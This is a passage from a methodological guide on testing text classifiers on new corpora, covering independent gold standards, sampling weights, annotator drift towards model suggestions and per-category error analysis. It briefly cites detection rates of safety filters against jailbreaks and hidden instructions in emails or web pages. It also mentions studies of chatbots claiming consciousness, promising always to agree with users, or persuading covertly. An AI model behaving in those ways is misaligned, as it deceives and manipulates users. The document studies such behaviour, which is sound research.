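The held-out recall is 0.90 however the classifier labels those 400 texts, because none of them can be in the test set. The problem is worse if the researchers take their negative examples from texts without a keyword, because the keyword alone then separates the two groups, much as the identity of a data set revealed the label in Fomin's study.

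Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, found this kind of selection in a test set for the Grievance Dictionary, a weighted word list for measuring grievance and 21 related themes, such as desperation and weaponry, in threat assessment. The test set held 2,000 sentences in five languages. Half were supposed to be random, but every sentence in that half scored below 0.05 on the word list, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero. Every sentence in the other half scored at least 0.30.

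Annotators still marked at least one theme in 228 of the 1,000 sentences that the list had scored near zero, compared with 457 in the other half. Most of the 228 were slight or ambiguous, and annotators rated only 27 as moderate or strong. But some sentences clearly express a grievance without using any typical word, as in the paper's example "They took everything from me. Tomorrow, they will answer for it."

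Tian and Rizoiu then built a new test set that included 1,500 sentences drawn at random before anyone ran the word list. They scored the list and a neural classifier on these and on two groups chosen by the list. The figures are AUCs averaged over themes:

| | Sentences the list scored high | Random sentences | Sentences the list scored near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.781 | 0.628 | 0.512 |
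| Neural classifier | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.578 |

Because of how the sentences in the last column were selected, the list gives almost all of them the same score, so it performs near chance there. The neural classifier doesn't use the list, but it also does much better on the sentences the list picked, probably because these express grievance more openly. A test set chosen by keyword can therefore overstate how well a classifier performs, even if the classifier doesn't use the keywords.

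In the random sample, 12.9 per cent of the sentences contained at least one theme. The rate was higher in both halves of the old test set, even the half that the list had scored near zero (22.8 per cent). The two rounds of annotation must have differed in their standards or their texts, so we can't use the old figures to estimate what share of all grievances the list misses.

Researchers who have to use keywords can estimate what they miss by labelling a random sample of the texts the search did not return. In the invented collection, suppose the search returned 800 texts and left 9,200. If 13 out of 300 texts chosen at random from those 9,200 belong to the category, the search missed about 9,200 × 13 / 300 ≈ 400 members, which is 40 per cent of all the texts in the category.

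### How much of the gap comes from vocabulary

In most of the experiments that allow a comparison, unknown words account for a small part of the loss. Ihshaish and colleagues measured the effect of unknown words on the repair notes, where the classifier predicted which parts the workshop would replace. Its macro-F1 was 0.910 with the aviation word vectors and 0.861 with GloVe. The aviation vectors covered 75 words that GloVe lacked, and three quarters of the test notes contained at least one of them. When the researchers hid these words from the classifier that used the aviation vectors, its score fell to 0.882. Unknown words therefore accounted for 0.028 of the 0.049 difference, though the figure varied from 0.005 to 0.042 between training runs.

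This difference is between two sets of word vectors on the same held-out notes, so it can't be read as the share of a cross-corpus gap. For scale, losing 75 technical words lowered the score by about three points, while many of the cross-corpus gaps in earlier sections are above ten. The three-point drop may overstate the effect of missing words, because the classifier had learned to rely on the 75 words and lost them only in the test. A classifier trained without them could have relied more on the remaining words.

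They also checked whether the errors fell on reports with unknown words. Of the technicians' reports written before the repair, 38.3 per cent contained a word unknown to GloVe, but only 21 per cent of the misclassified ones did. Given an overall error rate of about 13 per cent, the classifier misclassified roughly 7 per cent of reports with an unknown word and 17 per cent of the others. Report length may explain this, since longer reports contain more unknown words but also more evidence.

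A third test comes closer to a change of corpus. NASA collects voluntary reports on aviation safety, and sometimes two people report the same event. Ihshaish and colleagues trained classifiers on the first person's account and tested them on 1,530 held-out events with both accounts. Macro-F1 was 0.165 to 0.187 lower on the second account than on the first. Nearly all of the loss came from very short second accounts. When the second account was at least 70 per cent as long as the first, the loss was between 0.001 and 0.018, too small to distinguish from chance. A different person's choice of words therefore made little difference to the score if the account was about as complete. But both people wrote for the same reporting system, and NASA's analysts edit the reports, so the vocabularies probably differ less than those of manifestos and speeches.

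One of Islam and Surdeanu's filters for unsafe prompts, trained on a collection called AEGIS2.0, also scored higher on that collection's own test set (87.4 out of 100) than on two others (75.0 and 57.1). They report low similarity in wording between training and test data in every pairing, including those from the same collection, so shared wording is unlikely to explain the higher score. The collections differ in their labelling rules and mix of categories, either of which could explain much of the drop.

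Vocabulary matters much more when the task depends on individual words, as lemmatisation does. Of the 316 distinct lemmas in the gold standard for the Marseille inventories, 68.0 per cent were missing from the largest existing collection of analysed Latin, most of which is by Thomas Aquinas. When Pizzorno gave five existing Latin models the lexicon, their lemma scores rose by 13 to 24 points.

The same study shows that coverage can be only weakly related to accuracy on other tasks. Pizzorno corrected about 200 sentences at a time and trained a new model after each round. After the first round, the share of missing lemmas had fallen from 68.0 to 36.1 per cent, but accuracy in labelling parts of speech had also fallen, from 0.801 to 0.743. This was mainly because the new model mislabelled prepositions such as *de* and *in*, which are among the most common words in the training data. It labelled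 only 11.1 per cent of the prepositions correctly, compared with 98.1 per cent for the model trained on Aquinas.

Between the fifth and ninth rounds, accuracy rose from 0.829 to 0.977 with almost no new vocabulary, as the share of missing lemmas fell only from 15.5 to 13.3 per cent. Pizzorno also rebuilt the word vectors just before the two largest jumps in accuracy, so the extra sentences may not be the only cause.

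A researcher can extend the masking test to estimate how much unknown words reduce accuracy for a particular pair of corpora. For the manifesto classifier, this would mean deleting phrases from the list, rarest first, until unknown words are as common in the held-out statements as in the speeches, and then scoring the statements again. The statements' labels, segmentation and topic mix stay the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the missing phrases. Retraining the classifier after the deletions would also show how far the remaining phrases can make up for the missing ones.

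## Building a small gold standard with independent labels

The tests in the last three sections need test labels that aren't biased in the classifier's favour. A gold standard should therefore be labelled independently, by someone who has neither labelled the training data nor seen the classifier's predictions.

### When one labeller does both jobs

Suppose a language model labels parliamentary sentences by topic, first a large training set and then 1,000 test sentences, 100 of which are about pensions. The codebook (the written definitions of the topics) puts pensions under welfare, but the model always puts them under economy. It labels everything else correctly. A classifier trained on these labels matches the test labels on 850 sentences, including 90 about pensions, so its accuracy seems to be 0.85. By the codebook, those 90 are wrong, and the other 10 pension sentences, which the classifier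 put under welfare, are right. Its real accuracy is (850 − 90 + 10) / 1,000 = 0.77. Testing on another 1,000 sentences labelled by the same model would give about 0.85 again.

Using a different language model for the test labels may not solve the problem, because models can share biases. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both now old models, label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 themes. GPT-4's average F1 against the majority view of five human annotators was 0.47, and Llama's was 0.44. But Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so a test set labelled by GPT-4 would have made Llama look much better than the human labels did. Noise in the human labels probably explains some of this difference, since annotators often disagreed about these themes.

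Graehl saw the effect of labelling habits after adding human-labelled collections to the privacy tagger's training texts, which language models had labelled. F1 rose by ten points on human-labelled test sets but barely changed on text labelled by language models. If the tagger had just become better at finding personal details, both scores should have risen, though the added collections may also have resembled the human-labelled test texts in other ways.

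### The same classifier on two sets of labels

*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier's scores on model-made and human labels, using car adverts from Autotrader UK. Each advert comes with a list of about 150 features that the exact model of car can have. For each feature, the classifier has to mark the words that mention it or report that there are none. The classifier, a small language model called Qwen3.5-4B, was trained only on labels from a larger model, Gemini. It reached an F1 of 68.4 (out of 100) on 111 other adverts that Gemini had labelled, but only 55.2 on 210 adverts that people had labelled.

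The researchers don't attribute the whole 13.2-point gap to the labels, because the adverts differ too. Rare features are harder to find, and the two sets contain different proportions of them, but the researchers found that this would explain only about one point. The score of 68.4 may also be slightly too high, because they used the same 111 adverts to choose among three versions of the classifier.

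The human labels also contain mistakes. The researchers audited 60 disagreements between the classifier and the human labels and found that annotator errors caused about a third of them. For example, the classifier linked the word "Immobiliser" in an advert to the feature of that name, but no annotator did. In another case, an annotator linked "DAB Radio" to a feature called "Exterior Pack - Energy Orange".

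Mistakes in the human labels could account for nearly the whole gap. On the 210 adverts, the classifier missed 962 features that the human labels contained and flagged 674 that they lacked. If a third of each were mistakes in the human labels, correcting them would raise F1 by roughly 12 points. This is a rough estimate from 60 cases. It is also one-sided, because the audit covered only disagreements, so mistakes that the classifier and the annotators share still count as correct answers.

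The human labels weren't fully independent. An earlier Gemini model had marked the likely mentions of features, and the annotators then corrected its work, so shared mistakes are possible. These may make the gap too small, while another bias makes it too large.

Gemini also labelled the 210 test adverts, and its labels scored 70.2 against the human ones. A better comparison would score the classifier on those adverts against both sets of labels, so that both scores came from the same texts.

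### From the target corpus to a frozen test set

A researcher building a gold standard first decides which texts belong to the target corpus. Osnabrügge and colleagues took the record of the New Zealand Parliament and removed speeches by the Speaker, interjections without a named member, texts of fewer than 40 characters, and speeches in Māori without an official translation. The team's accuracy figures apply only to the 290,456 speeches that remained.

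Next, a random number generator should choose the texts, because people who choose by hand may prefer clear examples. The dispute over the new ImageNet test sets showed how much the choice of examples can change a score.

The researcher then divides the texts into units, normally the same ones the classifier will receive in use. Osnabrügge and colleagues kept speeches whole because they later analysed speeches, and because using one label per speech let the coder label many more of them.

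The label definitions should be the same as for the training data, or the gap will partly reflect differences between the definitions. They also need to cover awkward cases. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied how people's use of chatbots changes over time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. To check its judgements, they each labelled conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on only 62 per cent, with a kappa of 0.25. In 52 of their 97 disagreements, one chose "not completed" and the other "completed", mostly for conversations with no real task, such as a user who only says "Hi". One more line in the definitions might have prevented about half of the disagreements. A practice round on texts outside the sample is an easy way to find such cases.

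The annotators then label the texts without seeing the classifier's predictions. If the aim is to test how well the classifier can label texts from the text itself, the annotators should also be given only the information it receives. Osnabrügge and colleagues gave their coder only the words of each speech, without the date or the speaker.

A second person labels part of the sample without seeing the first person's labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of those. The agreement between the two sets of labels indicates how consistently people can apply the definitions, and so roughly how high a classifier can score.

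The annotators should settle their disagreements before anyone compares the labels with the predictions. Three or more annotators can take a majority vote, and two can discuss the case or ask a third person. Some researchers drop the ambiguous texts instead, which tends to raise the score because classifiers also make more errors on those texts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this in *How People Use ChatGPT* when they checked a program that sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. They labelled about 50 conversations from each of four countries and dropped the ambiguous ones, and the program's accuracy on the remaining 194 was 0.88. If they had started with exactly 200 and the program had got all six dropped conversations wrong, accuracy would have been 0.855, so dropping them did little harm.

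Finally, the researcher freezes the labels and scores the classifier once. Anyone who also needs labelled texts to choose a cut-off should set some aside for that purpose. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 70 per cent of its human-labelled chatbot responses to set cut-offs and kept the other 30 per cent only for the final score. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the persuasive tactics of covert AI accounts in a discontinued experiment, two annotators judged a language model's labels on 400 examples, and the researchers then scored a revised version of the model on the same examples. Because those examples were no longer new, the second score is probably somewhat too high.

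After scoring, people look for mistakes in the gold labels where the classifier lost points, so correcting only the mistakes they find will usually favour the classifier. A fairer correction would also recheck a random sample of the texts it apparently got right.

These steps vary across the two cases already introduced and a third, *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026). Kim and Yang's classifier labels each sentence of a language model's reasoning by its role, such as claim, evidence or self-monitoring. They trained it on about 100,000 sentences labelled by language models, then tested it against human labels.

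| | New Zealand speeches | Sentences of model reasoning | ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gold standard | 4,165 | 400 | 194 |
| Draw | Random | Stratified by language model and label | Random, about 50 per country |
| Annotators | One trained coder | Three senior researchers | One of the two authors |
| Second opinion | Three more coders on 250 speeches | Kappa of 0.67 between annotators | None reported |
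| Source of the classifier's labels | Manifesto Project coders | Language models | No training labels, only a prompt with definitions |
| Score against the gold standard | Accuracy 0.41 (44 topics) | Macro-F1 0.67 | Accuracy 0.88 (type of use) |

The speeches come closest to the full procedure, but even their labels are not fully independent. The main coder had also coded New Zealand's manifestos for the Manifesto Project, and the source corpus includes statements from those manifestos. If the coder had personal coding habits, the classifier could have learned some of them, which would make the measured gap slightly too small. The three extra coders were a check on this, but the Manifesto Project had trained them too.

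Hand-labelling also takes less time than it may seem. The main coder labelled 4,165 speeches in 52.5 hours, or about 45 seconds each. At that speed, 300 speeches would take less than four hours.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A simple random sample gives every text in the target corpus the same chance of selection, so the sample's accuracy, recall, precision and category shares directly estimate those of the whole corpus. But rare categories hardly appear in it. Akpinar and colleagues wanted to detect eight worrying behaviours in chatbot responses, such as claiming to be conscious or promising to always agree with the user. Even in a collection designed to provoke these behaviours, only 2.7 per cent of the labels were positive. A random sample of 300 of those labels would contain about eight positive ones, spread over eight behaviours.

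A stratified sample divides the corpus into groups (strata) and draws a fixed number of texts from each, so small groups get more attention than their size would give them. To estimate accuracy for the whole corpus, the researcher has to undo this by weighting each group by its true share:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{a}_h,$$

where $\hat{a}_h$ is the accuracy in the sample from group $h$ and $W_h$ is that group's share of the corpus. The researcher should therefore record these shares when drawing the sample.

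Hicke and Tomlinson's check shows how much the weights can matter. They drew 300 conversations, 100 with each of GPT-4o-mini's three labels, and annotated them without seeing those labels. The table leaves out conversations they skipped because they weren't in English. The shares in the second column are implied by their published totals.

| GPT-4o-mini's label | Share of the corpus | First annotator agrees | Second annotator agrees |
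|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | about 82% | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partially completed | about 5% | 20 of 87 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Not completed | about 13% | 55 of 93 (59%) | 13 of 98 (13%) |
| All, unweighted | | 52% | 39% |
| All, weighted | | 72% | 81% |

The model seems to agree more with the first annotator until the results are weighted, when it agrees more with the second. The weighted figures are the right estimates for the corpus as a whole, but they depend mostly on the "completed" label, which is by far the most common. The third row is more useful for studying failed conversations. In that row, the second annotator rejected 85 of the model's 98 labels.

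Weighting also changes recall. Measured against the first annotator's labels, the model found 55 of the 75 uncompleted conversations in the sample, or 73 per cent. But 6 of the 20 it missed came from the "completed" group, where each sampled conversation represents many more in the corpus. After weighting, recall falls to about 52 per cent. Those six account for more than 40 per cent of the estimated number of uncompleted conversations, so two or three fewer would have changed the result considerably. Sampling by predicted label gives good estimates of precision, but the recall estimate can depend on a few texts.

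Precision for a single predicted label needs no weights, because all the texts used to calculate it come from the same group. Weights also make little difference if accuracy is similar in all groups. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sampled about equally from four countries, although India supplied 44 per cent of the conversations and Pakistan only 15 per cent. The published figures suggest that weighting by country would raise the program's accuracy only from 0.88 to about 0.89.

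In a targeted sample, the researcher picks texts that are likely to be informative, and each text's chance of being chosen is often unknown. Akpinar and colleagues chose 644 responses in this way, and a human annotator gave them 2,959 yes-or-no labels. The labels that language models had assigned to the training data agreed with 92.4 per cent of the human labels. The researchers note that this figure describes the targeted sample and not the accuracy of the labels in general.

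They also tested their detectors on real conversations with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot. They drew 100 cases that at least one of two detectors had flagged, labelled them without knowing which detector had flagged them, and weighted the results to account for the sampling. The simpler detector, a logistic regression, had an estimated precision of 38 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on the held-out human-labelled responses. Precision fell less, from 86 to 76 per cent, for a two-stage version that uses a language model to check the first detector's flags. The Replika figures are averages over six behaviours and the held-out figures over eight, and 100 cases leave wide margins of error, but a halving of precision would be hard to notice without these labels. The sample contains no unflagged cases, so it can't show how many instances the detectors missed.

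| Sample | Accuracy on the corpus | Precision | Recall | Category shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | Yes, but noisy for rare categories | Yes, but noisy for rare categories | Yes |
| Stratified, with known weights | Yes, after weighting | Yes, after weighting if the groups are not the predicted labels | Yes, after weighting, but often noisy | Yes, after weighting |
| Random sample of flagged texts only | No | Yes | No | No |
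| Targeted, with unknown chances of selection | No | No | No | No |

A targeted sample can still help find mistakes, but a random sample is usually the safest choice for a first gold standard. A researcher can add a sample for rare categories and keep it separate from the random one.

### How far annotators drift towards a model's suggestions

Having people check a language model's labels may be cheaper than having them label from scratch. Schroeder and colleagues tested this approach on their New York quotes with 410 crowd workers. Five workers labelled each quote without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested themes as a line of text below the quote, as the same line with a note that it came from an AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

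| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

(The F1 of 0.79 is for suggestions shown as plain text.)

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the 32-point rise in its F1 came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama's F1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions took a few seconds longer to label, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They were more confident in their answers and agreed with one another more. Some of that agreement came from everyone seeing the same suggestions, so it is weaker evidence of good labels than researchers normally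 take high agreement to be.

The drift also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Without suggestions, annotators found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, compared with 19 when they had suggestions.

This experiment can't show whose labels were better. The themes leave a lot to judgement, and the workers had no special training, so the suggestions may sometimes have corrected oversights. The experiment also doesn't show how much the suggestions would influence experts, or what would happen with clearer categories. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on labelling educational data, cites earlier work in which suggestions from a language model lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong. Whichever labels were better, a score against labels the model influenced can't show how well the model agrees with people who label on their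 own.

The influence is even stronger if annotators only mark a model's labels as right or wrong. *How Far Did They Go?* created its gold standard for cognitive biases this way, by reversing each label that an annotator had marked as incorrect. Any label that an annotator was unsure about but did not mark as wrong then counts as agreement.

Models can also influence a gold standard after annotation is finished. Ventirozos and colleagues compared their annotators with Gemini to find careless ones. They planned to flag anyone who agreed poorly with both Gemini and other annotators, but nobody met both conditions, partly because few adverts had two annotators. They then removed two of the 44 annotator accounts for poor agreement with Gemini alone, after checking by hand that both had misunderstood the task. They replaced the 30 records from these accounts with Gemini's labels but kept the affected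 adverts out of the human-labelled test, so the score of 55.2 is unaffected. Without the manual check, this screening could remove annotators only because they disagree with the model.

Researchers can use a model's help and still collect independent labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study that infers facts about speakers from what they say, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. The model's answer can then reveal things that people overlooked, such as that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. Researchers who use this method should calculate the classifier's score against the first answers, and can report its score against the revised ones beside it.

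*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), on labelling historical documents, instead shows people two conflicting answers from different models, so that there is no single suggestion to accept. This makes people less likely to defer to either model, but it only works when the models disagree. When both make the same mistake, as GPT-4 and Llama may often have done in the vaccine conversations, nobody checks the text.

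A language model can sometimes replace a human annotator. *Modernizing Ground Truth* describes the Alternative Annotator Test, in which at least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The model can replace a person if it matches the group at least as well as an individual person does. In a similar comparison, Ventirozos and colleagues found that Gemini agreed with a human annotator at a kappa of 0.68, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.64, though on a different and smaller set of examples. Such a result supports using Gemini to label more training data. It is a weaker reason to use Gemini for the test labels, because the classifier would then be scored against the same labeller it learned from, and its score would not reflect the remaining differences between Gemini and people.

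## Finding missing coverage category by category

A researcher can use the same gold-standard labels to score a classifier both overall and on each category. The category scores can reveal categories that the classifier almost never recognises in the new corpus, even when the overall score looks acceptable.

### What the overall score hides

Osnabrügge and colleagues report recall for each of their 44 topics. The table below shows eight of these topics. Top-3 accuracy is the share of a topic's texts for which the classifier ranked the right topic among the three most probable.

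| Topic | Speeches | Recall, manifestos | Recall, speeches | Top-3, manifestos | Top-3, speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 177 | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Political authority | 775 | 0.460 | 0.570 | 0.720 | 0.831 |
| Democracy | 305 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.725 | 0.748 |
| Equality | 111 | 0.462 | 0.261 | 0.789 | 0.712 |
| Government efficiency | 191 | 0.453 | 0.267 | 0.754 | 0.681 |
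| Freedom and human rights | 78 | 0.385 | 0.064 | 0.643 | 0.372 |
| Political corruption | 50 | 0.273 | 0.060 | 0.508 | 0.180 |
| Constitutionalism | 162 | 0.252 | 0.012 | 0.587 | 0.099 |

The classifier recognised education almost as well in speeches as in manifestos, and political authority better in speeches. But it found only 2 of the 162 speeches on constitutionalism and 5 of the 78 on freedom and human rights. With its manifesto recall on both topics, it would have labelled about 64 more speeches correctly. That would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, because so few speeches are about these topics. The classifier did nearly as badly on political corruption, civic mindedness and free market economy. The five topics cover 406 speeches, almost a tenth of the gold standard, and the classifier got 19 of them right.

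The classifier assigned constitutionalism to 465 of the 290,456 speeches in the corpus, while the coder's labels imply about 11,300. In 1993, during the years these speeches cover, New Zealand passed a reform that replaced its electoral system. A historian who counted the classifier's labels would conclude that members of parliament hardly ever discussed the constitution in those years.

The top-3 columns help to separate near misses from cases where the classifier no longer recognises the topic. Recall on equality fell from 0.462 to 0.261, but the right topic was still among the top three for 71 per cent of the speeches. The classifier often ranks equality second or third, so adjusting its probabilities might recover some of these speeches. For constitutionalism, top-3 accuracy fell from 0.587 to 0.099, so a small adjustment would not help.

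Recall alone can also hide a drop in precision. Democracy has a recall of 0.449 in both corpora, but the classifier gave this label to 12.5 per cent of all speeches, while the coder gave it to only 7.3 per cent of the sample. At 12.5 per cent, the classifier would have labelled about 520 of the 4,165 sampled speeches as democracy, and 137 of those labels were right. Its precision on speeches was therefore about 0.26, compared with 0.43 on manifestos.

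Safety filters show the same unevenness. Fomin compared his classifier, tested on data sets left out of its training, with two filters from Meta:

| Type of prompt | Fomin's classifier | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 69.7% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's safety training) | 71.2% | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Instructions hidden in emails or web pages | 66.7% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
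| Attempts to extract hidden information | 79.2% | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Harmless prompts flagged by mistake | 6.8% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

LlamaGuard catches nearly all harmful requests but fewer than one in six extraction attempts, so its overall detection rate would depend mostly on how many of each the test contained. Even a category score can average over large differences within the category. Fomin's classifier caught 90.8 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8 per cent of those in HarmBench.

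### Reading a confusion matrix for the cause

A low score for a category doesn't explain itself. The confusion matrix gives the first clue, because it shows where a category's missed texts went and where its wrongly included texts came from. The usual readings are only starting points, since other causes can produce the same pattern:

| Pattern | First reading | Other possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
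| Low recall, with errors spread over many categories | The training data lack examples of this kind | The definition only says what the category excludes | Compare the missed texts with the category's training examples |
| Low recall, with most errors in one other category | The two definitions overlap | Many texts belong to both categories, or the gold labels are inconsistent | Have two people relabel the missed texts from the definitions alone |
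| Low precision, with fairly high recall | The category has become a catch-all | The category is rare in the new corpus, or the cut-off is too low | Read the wrongly included texts and look for something they share |

The first reading can mislead for constitutionalism. Osnabrügge and colleagues print the full 44-topic matrix only for the manifestos, where the classifier labelled 39 of the 155 held-out statements on constitutionalism correctly and put 46 under democracy. This points to overlapping definitions, and the two topics do overlap, since one of the study's example sentences for constitutionalism is about choosing between two voting systems.

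This overlap seems to explain only a small part of the collapse. The study's 8-topic version merges constitutionalism, democracy, and freedom and human rights into one category, so a constitutional speech misclassified as democracy would count as correct there. The coder put 545 speeches in the merged category, and the 8-topic classifier found 37.1 per cent of them, or about 202. The 44-topic classifier had already found 137 of the 305 speeches on democracy. If the 8-topic version found at least as many of those, it found at most 65 of the other 240, or 27 per cent, so most speeches on the constitution and human rights must have ended up outside the merged category.

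This makes missing training examples the likelier cause, but their number alone doesn't explain the problem. The training data contained roughly 465 statements on constitutionalism and 550 on nationalisation, yet recall on nationalisation fell only from 0.435 to 0.344. Perhaps manifestos discuss the constitution differently from speeches on particular bills.

The gold labels may also be part of the problem. Three extra coders checked a sample of the speeches, and on average they chose the same topic as the main coder, out of 44, only half the time. If the main coder used "constitutionalism" more broadly than the Manifesto Project does, some of the 160 misses would not be classifier errors. Someone would have to read those speeches to find out.

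The catch-all pattern appears in the ChatGPT study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. One of their classifiers sorts conversations into asking for information, doing a task, and expressing oneself. On their 194 hand-labelled conversations, "expressing" had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35, so the classifier used the label about 2.2 times as often as the annotator (0.78 / 0.35). F1 was 0.84 for asking and 0.77 for doing.

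Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked this against the conversations. Most of those labelled "expressing" combined something personal with a request, such as a worry about symptoms followed by a question about a medicine. The classifier gave more weight to the personal part, and the annotator to the request. More training data would not settle which is right. The study needs either a rule for mixed conversations or the option of giving them two labels. For now, the researchers treat the classifier's figures for expressive use, which reach about a fifth of conversations, as upper bounds.

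Sometimes the pattern of scores across categories is more informative than the worst score. Kim and Yang's classifier for sentences of model reasoning had F1 scores from 0.547 to 0.821. It scored highest on qualifiers, which hedge a statement and usually contain clear verbal cues. It scored lowest on warrants, the often unstated links between evidence and a claim, which overlap with neighbouring labels.

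Precision was higher than recall for seven of the eight labels. For self-monitoring, precision was 0.803 and recall was 0.585. The classifier assigns a label only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so a lower cut-off might recover many of the missed sentences without changing the definitions or the training data.

Kim and Yang attribute most of the remaining errors to the difficulty of the task, because the classifier's macro-F1 of 0.666 is close to the annotators' kappa of 0.672. These are different measures, so their closeness is weak evidence for that explanation. A better check would compare annotators' agreement on warrants with their agreement on qualifiers, but the paper gives only one kappa for all the labels.

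### The codebook audit

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, turned this kind of checking into a fixed procedure. They studied language models that label texts by following a written codebook, without training examples for the task. When such a model does badly on a category, the problem may be in the model, the codebook or the human labels used to score it.

Their first codebook sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. They had Llama-3.3-70B label 573 reports, then used two rules to choose categories for review. The first rule was to choose the category with the lowest F1 if it was clearly below the next lowest. This was "other", with an F1 of 0.404 (the next lowest was 0.597). The second was to choose the category with the largest difference between precision and recall if that difference was clearly larger than chance would explain.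 This was government attacks on civilians, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46.

For each main pattern of errors, Tai and Li then read five to ten of the affected reports alongside the codebook, the human label and the model's label. They assigned the pattern to one of four causes:

- The model ignored a clear rule.
- The human label contradicted a clear rule, or similar reports had different human labels.
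- The codebook was unclear, and rewording would fix it.
- Settling the matter would take a new rule about what the category means.

They reworded the codebook only if the same unclear clause caused the trouble in most of the reports they had read.

The model labelled 42 per cent of the "other" reports correctly, 30 per cent as assassinations, 12 per cent as terrorism and the rest as several other types. The codebook caused these errors. It defined "other" mainly as whatever fitted no other category, and it counted a body with bullet wounds as an assassination without requiring any sign that the killers had singled out the victim. With a trained classifier, the same spread of errors would suggest missing training examples.

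The most common error for attacks on civilians (24 per cent) was to label them as attacks on militants. Human annotators had also been inconsistent, giving different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants. Although the error looks like the result of overlapping definitions, Tai and Li did not change that part of the codebook, because rewording it to match inconsistent labels would have raised the score without improving the measurement.

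They then reworded the entries for "other" and assassination and tested the new codebook on 1,045 fresh reports. F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots. The riots score improved even though that entry was unchanged, because the model had often labelled riots as "other". Macro-F1 rose only from 0.731 to 0.734, partly because recall on attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26. A researcher who repairs one category should therefore rescore all the others.

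The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Council summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe. The model labelled 70 of 172 statements as descriptive, but 29 of those belonged in other categories. Two of the codebook's rules conflicted. One put statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something under "descriptive", while another allowed credit claims about the future.

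After Tai and Li resolved the conflict, F1 on 321 new statements rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for sharing credit and fell from 0.623 to 0.605 for the descriptive category. A repair can also help only one model. A further change based on the errors of another model, Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035.

Finding the weakest category took few labels. Tai and Li repeated their analysis on 200 samples, each with 20 reports per category drawn from their 573. "Other" had the lowest F1 in 96 per cent of the samples, and the confusion with assassination reappeared in 97 per cent. With the second codebook, the overuse of "descriptive" reappeared every time.

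Tai and Li don't propose 20 texts per category as a general rule, and there are two reasons not to treat it as one. The 200 draws came from the same small pool of reports (50 for most categories), so they overlapped heavily and were more alike than fresh samples would be. "Other" was also far behind the next category, and a smaller gap would take more labels to detect. It is also hard to get 20 texts per category from an unlabelled corpus. Since "other" makes up 6.5 per cent of the reports, a random sample would need about 300 reports to include 20 from that category.

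### Two warnings that need no target labels

Osnabrügge and colleagues suggest two ways to spot weak topics before anyone labels the target corpus. The simpler one is to check held-out accuracy by topic. Across topics, top-3 accuracy on manifestos and on speeches had a correlation of 0.79 (0.77 in their appendix). For exact matches, the correlation is 0.78, calculated from the published recalls for the 32 topics that the classifier got right at least once in the speeches.

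If a classifier can't recognise a topic in its source corpus, it will rarely do better on other text, but good held-out accuracy is less reliable evidence that it will do well there. Recall for technology and infrastructure, one of the best-recognised topics in the manifestos, fell by over 40 per cent on speeches. Constitutionalism and a topic covering groups such as women and the elderly both had a held-out recall of 0.252, but on speeches their recalls were 0.012 and 0.378 respectively.

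The second method, feature congruence, tests whether the classifier associates a topic with the same phrases in both corpora. For each topic $k$ and phrase $j$, the researchers fitted a straight line to the texts of one corpus,

$$\hat p_{ki} = \alpha + \beta_{jk}\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\hat p_{ki}$ is the probability that the classifier gives topic $k$ in text $i$, $x_{ij}$ is how frequent the phrase is in that text, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. Dividing the estimated slope $\beta_{jk}$ by its standard error gives a t-statistic $\tau_{jk}$, which is large and positive if the phrase reliably goes with the topic. They did this separately for the manifestos ($S$) and the speeches ($T$). The feature congruence of topic $k$ is the correlation between the two sets of t-statistics across phrases:

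$$F_k = \mathrm{corr}_j\!\left(\tau^S_{jk},\, \tau^T_{jk}\right).$$

Here is an invented example for the topic of defence:

| Phrase | t-statistic, manifestos | t-statistic, speeches |
|---|---|---|
| navy | 12 | 10 |
| soldier | 9 | 8 |
| peace | 4 | 1 |
| budget | −3 | 2 |

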